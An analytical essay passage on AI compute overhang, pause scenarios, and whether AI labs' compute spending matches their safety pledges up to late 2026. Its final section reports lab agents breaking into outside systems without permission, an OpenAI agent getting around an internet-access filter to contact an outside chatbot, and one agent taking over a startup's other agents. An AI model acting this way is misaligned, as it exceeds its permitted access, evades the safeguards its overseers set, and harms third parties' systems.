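Jones was right that training compute had room to grow, but wrong about how fast it would. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but it came five years later. At that average rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Jones had identified a likely reason for the slower pace, which was the limited supply of chips. The chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so several companies that each wanted 100 times as many would have bought up the whole supply and had to wait for more.

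The chip industry also had spare potential, which shortened the wait. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. He says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The overhang was therefore very large, and using it up took years of fast growth.

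### Busy chips and many copies

Existing chips can be switched to other work much faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If those three labs somehow took over all the rest, they would have three to five times as much, which is about one year's normal growth in training compute.

The labs have a larger reserve in their own data centers. In 100 days, OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 18 times as many operations as Grok 4's training took. This would have required OpenAI to stop serving customers and running experiments for over three months, and to train one model across many sites. Doing so for an ordinary product would be ruinous, but a lab might still consider it if it believed one more run would produce a decisive model.

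Training also creates a reserve when it ends, because the chips that trained the model are then free to run it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation where enough hardware already exists when someone develops the software for a powerful AI system that there will probably soon be many such systems.

Training compute gives a rough estimate of how many copies of a model the same chips could run. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, so the chips that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens in the same time, whatever the model's size. If a lab trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could then generate 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is about 100,000 copies running at once. The real number would be lower, because chips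 generating text spend much of their time moving data from memory and also have to process the text the copies read.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes memory and reading into account. It estimates how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. Dividing by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users accept, gives the number of copies:

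| Text the model reads per request | Output per second | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

Long programming or research tasks are closest to the bottom row. A fleet the size of OpenAI's has about a fifth of that compute, so it could run about 3 million copies on such tasks. The best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would reduce the number of copies, but it would still be far more than the number of people who do AI research.

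A lab could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, but only up to a point. To produce each token, the chips must load the model's parameters from memory, once for all the copies they are serving together. With few copies, this loading and other fixed delays take most of the time, so removing more copies hardly speeds up the rest. Epoch AI's figures imply that a rack of 72 chips needs at least 8 milliseconds per step with Kimi K2.6, or about 125 steps a second. If a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, the speed could approach 400 tokens a second. People speak at about 3 tokens a second, so one copy on these chips could produce words about a hundred times faster than a person, but not thousands of times faster.

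### A three-year pause

Suppose every lab stops large training runs for three years. If the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year, 27 times as much compute will be available for the next run (3 × 3 × 3). If chip buying also stops and only price-performance improves, by 30% a year, a dollar will buy about 2.2 times as much compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3).

Better methods could add to this. If researchers kept making training three times as efficient each year, which is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, the same chips would do another 27 times as much:

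| What stops for three years | What continues | Gain waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Chip buying and research on methods | about 730 times |
| Large runs and research on methods | Chip buying | 27 times |
| Large runs, research on methods and chip buying | Cheaper chips | 2.2 times per dollar |
| All AI and chip development | Nothing | none |

The figure of 730 is probably too high, because researchers find it hard to develop methods for large models without training any. Even so, the gain depends far more on what else stops than on how long the pause lasts. A ten-year pause in the third row would leave a gain of about 14 times per dollar, half the gain left by a three-year pause in the second row.

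Training compute normally grows about 4.2-fold a year, so a 27-fold increase would bring a little over two years' growth at once. Under the scaling laws for pre-training, an increase that large would cut a model's reducible error by 40% to 45%. A 2.2-fold increase equals about six and a half months of growth and would cut the error by 12% or 13%.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates, as a best guess, that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as one that can readily do 20% of them. On a logarithmic scale, a 27-fold increase covers about a third of that distance, and a 730-fold increase covers nearly three-quarters. If the guess is roughly right, a pause that stopped only the large runs could end with a jump across most of the range where AI is useful but still limited. The jump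 would be much smaller if the pause also stopped chip buying.

Some estimates of the jump are much higher. A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* (2024) argued that after three years a lab could do a training run 32,000 times larger, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for larger budgets. The chip factor requires performance per dollar to quadruple every year. If it improves by 30% a year instead, the chip factor is 2.2 and the total falls to about 1,100.

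The post argues that labs wouldn't fully catch up after a pause. With less demand from AI labs, companies would invest less in designing chips and building factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The commenter replied that the most likely pause would limit only the largest training runs, while customers would keep using existing models and companies would keep buying chips to serve them. Both can be right, because they refer to different rows of the table. A cap on training runs alone seems more politically plausible, and it would leave one of the larger overhangs.

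The size of the jump also depends on how fast the labs could use what had accumulated. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts a lab that catches up to where it would have been with one that resumes at its old pace. He expects an outcome in between, partly because labs learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ the year before. He also notes that a government could spread out the jump by raising a limit gradually instead of removing it on a fixed date.

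A pause isn't necessarily harmful, even if AI catches up quickly afterwards. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in two years, a three-year pause delays it by at least a year. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* weighs this delay against the later loss of time to study powerful models while they are still improving slowly. The pause does harm only if the lost study time is worth more than the delay.

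### The argument for starting early

Altman used the risk of an overhang as a reason to develop powerful AI soon. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he favored a gradual rather than sudden transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He also thought that a slow "takeoff", the period from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, would be easier to make safe. In the full text, reprinted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he added that many at OpenAI considered an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He wrote that an early AGI made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

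The reasoning is that an AGI built early would need most of the compute a lab could get. The lab couldn't run many copies or train a much larger successor until it had more chips, and people could use the wait to study the system and adapt. An AGI built ten years later, when chips were cheap and plentiful, could be copied many times immediately. Hadshar and Lintz make a similar case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* and add that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang.

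This works only if labs are already using most of the compute they could get. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* objected that they weren't, because they could still spend much more. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which supports the objection.

A year after Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (Obsolete, 2024), doubted that Altman would get the money, but noted that 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely argued that more chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about and speed up AI without a matching gain in understanding.

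Some readers defended Altman in the comments on *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. One, who works on AI chips, argued that the danger comes from idle chips, because if each new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see problems as they scale up and progress stays continuous. Another thought that an economy already full of capable AI would leave fewer easy opportunities for the first AGI to exploit. A third replied that if the danger is a world full of chips, it makes little sense to produce more of them. On this view, if the supply of chips is the main thing keeping the labs from building dangerous AI, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should be especially reluctant to increase it. The second commenter then conceded that he might have got carried away.

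The defenders have a point about chips that sit idle because nobody sees a use for them. But a chip that is answering customers' questions can be switched to running an AGI, so keeping it busy doesn't remove it from the overhang. More chip factories would also shorten the wait that Altman's argument depends on, because a lab that had just built an AGI would get its next tenfold increase in compute sooner. Altman could consistently want both an early AGI and more chips for other reasons, such as cheaper AI for everyone, but making more chips undermines this safety argument for building AGI early. Lovely later said the article had aged well, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

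Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument altogether in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that at first needs a large part of the world's compute might find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there could be a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for such efficiency gains because a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human brain and body use about as much power as a large light bulb.

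They also point out that if training needs more hardware than running the model does, finishing the training frees that hardware to run many copies. This is the more convincing objection, because it holds whenever AGI arrives. Even a lab that trains its first AGI early, on every chip it can get, will have all those chips free once training ends. Starting early would make this overhang smaller but couldn't remove it. The claim about thresholds is harder to assess because it depends on how far software can improve on fixed compute, which is unknown. Better chip designs would also still have to be manufactured.

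Their last objection is that building AI sooner doesn't solve the problem of making it safe. OpenAI answered in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That supports having capable models to study, but not necessarily building each one as early as possible. OpenAI has since come to expect steady progress toward AGI instead of a single breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If so, the world's chips will not all suddenly become more useful at once.

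### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, there should be examples in the history of other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), examining several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress and better inputs then let it catch up.

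The nearest case he found was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite reach the old trend line. Progress in fiber-optic cables also paused and then caught up, in a pattern that looked even more like an overhang, but the cause was internal, since the next design required three changes at once.

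Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled people also leave a field that has stopped. And if the paused technology accounted for much of the demand for its key input, progress on that input also slows. He concludes that an overhang in AI is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

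AI Impacts' page records a commenter's objection that AI may differ from most technologies. A pause stops research, which is the hard part of most technologies, but the main limit in AI might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The land speed record gives some support to this objection. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record stood still. If a pause stopped only large training runs, AI companies would still need chips to serve their customers, and chips would keep improving too. A ban on all AI would be more like the other cases, because it would remove one of the chipmakers' biggest markets. Heninger's search is therefore decent evidence against a jump after a broad ban, but weak evidence against one after a narrow cap.

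### What the shortage of 2026 changes

By 2026 the labs were short of compute. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that the labs worried they hadn't bought enough. According to Second Thoughts, rents for four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply after years of decline, because customers wanted every chip available. Much of the demand came from AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request.

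Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the gap could widen. The number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number people use has been growing about tenfold. The demand figures are poor, because nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens, and better methods keep reducing the compute each token takes. The chips of late 2025 could have handled all the world's traffic with Kimi K2.6, except for the longest requests, the kind that programming agents make. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the estimate represents its two authors' views, not those of the whole organization.

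The shortage leaves little of the overhang that Jones described. A hundred times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 would be $5 trillion, about five times the world's annual AI capital spending. No company has that much money in reserve to spend once it recognizes what AI can do. In this respect, Altman's argument fits 2026 better than 2023, because few idle chips would be available to an AGI built now.

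Even if few chips are sitting idle, a great many are in use. A lab that trained a much more capable model could move chips from its older models to the new one within days. The chip shortage makes this expensive, since the lab would have to turn away paying customers, but the new model might bring in more money than those customers would have.

The shortage also affects how much hardware would build up during a pause. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* treated the 2023 shortage as evidence against a jump, because chipmakers had been cautious about expanding even in a boom. The 2026 shortage is more a sign that chip buying would continue during a narrow pause. Suppose supply and demand are in balance, half of all AI chips are used for training and research, and training and research stop. The number of chips available to serve customers would immediately double. If demand kept growing tenfold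 a year and supply 3.4-fold, customers would be using all the freed chips in about eight months. Labs would then have good reason to buy more, and the stock could keep tripling each year.

Demand would probably grow more slowly than that, because much of the recent growth came from new models that could do new things. Evans wrote in July, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, that the shortage came almost entirely from software development and would pass as about a trillion dollars' worth of new data centers opened. Altman also warned in November of a possible oversupply. If the new data centers open and customers don't come, the world will have its first large stock of idle AI chips, and a lab with a better model could rent them almost at once.

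## What lab leaders said and did before July 2026

Leaders of several of the companies buying these chips had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. Whether buying chips contradicts a warning depends on what the speaker promised. Some lab heads only described a danger, while others said they would stop if a condition was met, such as a model passing a danger threshold, rivals stopping too, or a government stepping in. A lab that buys chips while its condition is unmet hasn't broken its word, though it may have chosen a condition that is unlikely to be met.

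### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and include every major developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Musk, who had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", signed the letter. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* notes that he announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. He had registered it in Nevada the same month as the letter.

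Musk arguably still kept to the letter's terms. The letter covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and xAI said its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than that. Grok-1 also came out in November 2023, after the six months had passed, and no other lab had paused. But the signatories had complained about an "out-of-control race", and Musk had added another competitor to it.

Musk then expanded xAI's computing capacity very fast. The company's two Colossus data centers in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million at the second site. Musk has put the risk of an AI catastrophe as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. xAI publishes danger thresholds for its models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure linking a breach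 of those thresholds to a release decision. It is therefore hard to say what would count as xAI breaking its own rules.

### OpenAI

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman, months before he co-founded OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first.

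In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sets no conditions and doesn't mention training, chips or a pause, so a lab could buy any amount of hardware without violating it.

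In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more specific promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would decide for itself when a rival qualified. In the 2023 essay that included his overhang argument, Altman also wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grew.

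OpenAI's compute then grew about fourfold a year. In January 2025 it announced Stargate with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Altman had said that labs might have to restrain fast growth in compute together. The developers never agreed to limit compute, so OpenAI didn't breach his condition, but its compute was among the fastest-growing.

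OpenAI's firmest commitment was its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, on a scale whose top level was "critical". OpenAI didn't classify any model as critical before July 2026, so by its own measurements it never had to stop development. It also loosened the rules during that time. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute noted that the updated framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

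Altman's tone also changed. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, he named only one downside, change in the job market. Obsolete attributes such shifts mostly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the executives may have changed their minds as AI developed. If Altman had come to think the danger was smaller, the spending of 2025 and 2026 fits his beliefs better than his 2015 post would suggest. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

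### Google DeepMind

Shane Legg wrote in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Hassabis also said in 2026 that he would support a pause, and Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these calls depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first or defined what would start the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

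That condition was far from being met before July 2026, so no amount of spending by Google would have contradicted Hassabis. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, which was a quarter of all the AI compute ever sold and more than any other company owned. But Hassabis runs only one division of Google. The company says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so it would probably have bought many of these chips even without a frontier lab.

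Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole, has said less. In a 2023 interview with CBS, he described the downside of AI as the possibility that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The CBS narrator then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. It isn't clear whether Pichai meant that.

Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also included commitments to pause regardless of what rivals did. One of the institute's reviewers judged that the company has since effectively voided them.

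### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic made more promises than the other labs, which gives critics more to check. The oldest dispute is over whether it promised not to advance the frontier. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

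Many readers concluded that Anthropic would build powerful models to study but wouldn't release one that pushed the frontier forward. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on many tests. Several people, including Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, then said that Amodei had privately given them the same impression. But Anthropic had never published such a promise. Its published statements were narrower and concerned keeping research private and being careful about when to demonstrate it. The accusation of a broken promise therefore rests on people's memories of private conversations, though the similarity of those memories is some evidence for it.

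By then, Anthropic was telling investors something quite different. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. It's hard to see how a company could repay its investors if it trained such a model and kept it private. The document gave readers little reason to expect Anthropic to stay behind the frontier.

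### The pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities, or train a stronger one, until specified safeguards were in place. The company acknowledged that this could require it to pause training if its models improved faster than its safety measures. The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

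Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's first version included an exception letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

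In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a lab might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. The RAND Corporation, for instance, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

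The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
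| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" sets a high bar, which for AI research is a model that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year.

These commitments don't cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes that revision's changes as mostly clarifications.

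Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on the promise. There is no public evidence that it trained a model past a threshold without the safeguards it had promised. It introduced stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons. It had narrowed the ASL-3 standard that same month, removing the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger came from many people misusing an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to the risk.

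Anthropic did not keep a smaller promise, made in 2023, to write its ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it described the higher levels as "largely undefined". In March 2025 it had already dropped a similar commitment to define the next level's tests.

The pause pledge is harder to judge. When Anthropic withdrew it, the company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In other words, Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would soon be hard. Withdrawing a pledge isn't the same as breaking it, and Anthropic had always told readers that the policy would change. But a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then.

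Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider the commitments broken. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but then softened. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy instead requires regular public reports on risk, including from some models used only inside the company. But Anthropic mostly writes and grades these reports itself, and a report of high risk is unlikely to alarm governments as much as a pause would.

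### Anthropic's compute deals

Anthropic expanded its compute quickly in the months after it dropped the pledge. In April 2026 it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, with a target of one gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips that year, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

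The xAI deal is unusual because it mostly moved existing chips from one lab to another. Colossus 1 alone had about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but renting it added nothing to the world's total. If Anthropic is the more careful company, the deal may have reduced the risk from those chips. However, xAI can put the rent toward expanding Colossus 2.

On June 10 a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom announced it was seeking about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026), a separate company will buy the chips with the borrowed money and lease the capacity to Anthropic. The same day, Amodei told Axios that governments should be able to stop companies from building systems they consider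 too dangerous. He had earlier put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

In June, Amodei made slowing down conditional on either a law or all the serious competitors joining. Neither condition had been met, so the financing was consistent with what he said. But each long contract makes a slowdown more expensive. If governments ordered one in 2028, Anthropic would still owe rent on the chips, and its lenders and suppliers would have reason to lobby against the order. Tech Times similarly argues that a slowdown would now disrupt repayment plans and chip orders as well as research.

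### Meta

Meta's leaders mostly didn't warn about extinction. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, saying only that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to that type of risk.

Meta scaled up its compute anyway. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, around 2.3 million H100-equivalents, though its AI lab could use only some of it. Late that year it also signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Zuckerberg promised the researchers he was recruiting "industry-leading levels of compute".

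The labs whose leaders warned the most about extinction show no sign of having held back on compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more compute than Meta's lab, whose leaders were less worried. The comparison is crude, because Meta turned seriously to frontier models only in 2025 and had fewer paying customers for them. Amodei might also have bought even more compute if he had been less worried.

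Meta had also promised to pause under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or voided such promises. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

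### Outside grades

The institute's July 2026 index is the latest broad grading of the labs' safety work. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

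| Lab | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, and Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-. The gap between those two labs and xAI is much too large to result from rounding.

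Every lab did badly on existential safety, which covers plans to control AI that matches or exceeds people. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy and scored higher than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers also criticized the testing. No company had run trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

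The grades have limits. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it often can't distinguish a lab with poor safety from one that discloses little. It rarely has evidence on some important practices, such as how much a lab invests in protecting its models from theft. It also isn't neutral. It published the 2023 pause letter, which at least one of the seven graders, Stuart Russell, signed. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy can therefore lose marks for that alone, although with 37 indicators the effect is probably small.

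The grades are also little help in judging whether the labs' purchases match their warnings, because none of the indicators measures how fast a lab adds compute or trains stronger models. Anthropic earned the best grade in a half-year when it dropped its pledge to pause and signed contracts for several gigawatts of new capacity. The graders marked it down for dropping the pledge but didn't assess the contracts.

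## What the labs said and did after July 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests. Until then, most of the labs' promises to slow down had depended on events that hadn't happened. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their work, but they kept releasing models and spending more on compute.

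### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted first. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and used the time to harden its research environments and expand its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

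Business Standard reports two reasons for the slowdown. One was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking, the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released the model on September 3 with restrictions. The release wouldn't necessarily have violated even the stricter 2023 version of the framework, which judged a model by the risk that remained after safeguards.

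A broader pause followed within weeks. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

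On September 28 OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater ability against its unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

It isn't clear whether the September pause has ended. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November, and quotes a startup founder complaining that an Astra 6.2 agent had taken over the startup's other agents. So OpenAI was again letting customers use a model of roughly that class with tools. It is harder to tell whether training has resumed, because OpenAI could have trained both models before the pause and may still be holding back something stronger. If Astra 6.2 replaced the shelved GPT-6.1, customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a better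 Astra.

### The warnings of September

Two weeks before the broader pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines smarter than people. He now had a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. His main claim, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

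The words "for much longer" imply that OpenAI could responsibly keep going at full speed for a while. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which lets the company decide when. He didn't want to rely on unilateral restraint alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* quotes him as saying he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards.

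OpenAI was moving quickly the week that Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for caution. It had released Astra three days before his essay. On the day he published it, the company reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Two days later, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, found by a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI therefore probably already had a stronger model than its newest product when the essay came out.

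Pachocki also wrote in his essay that OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics research, but gave this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, objected that OpenAI wasn't trying to steer away from self-improvement at all, and that an AI able to do alignment research would look much like one able to build its successor. Pachocki hopes that such systems will solve alignment. If they do, the priority makes sense, but to find out, OpenAI will have to build something very close to what he is warning about.

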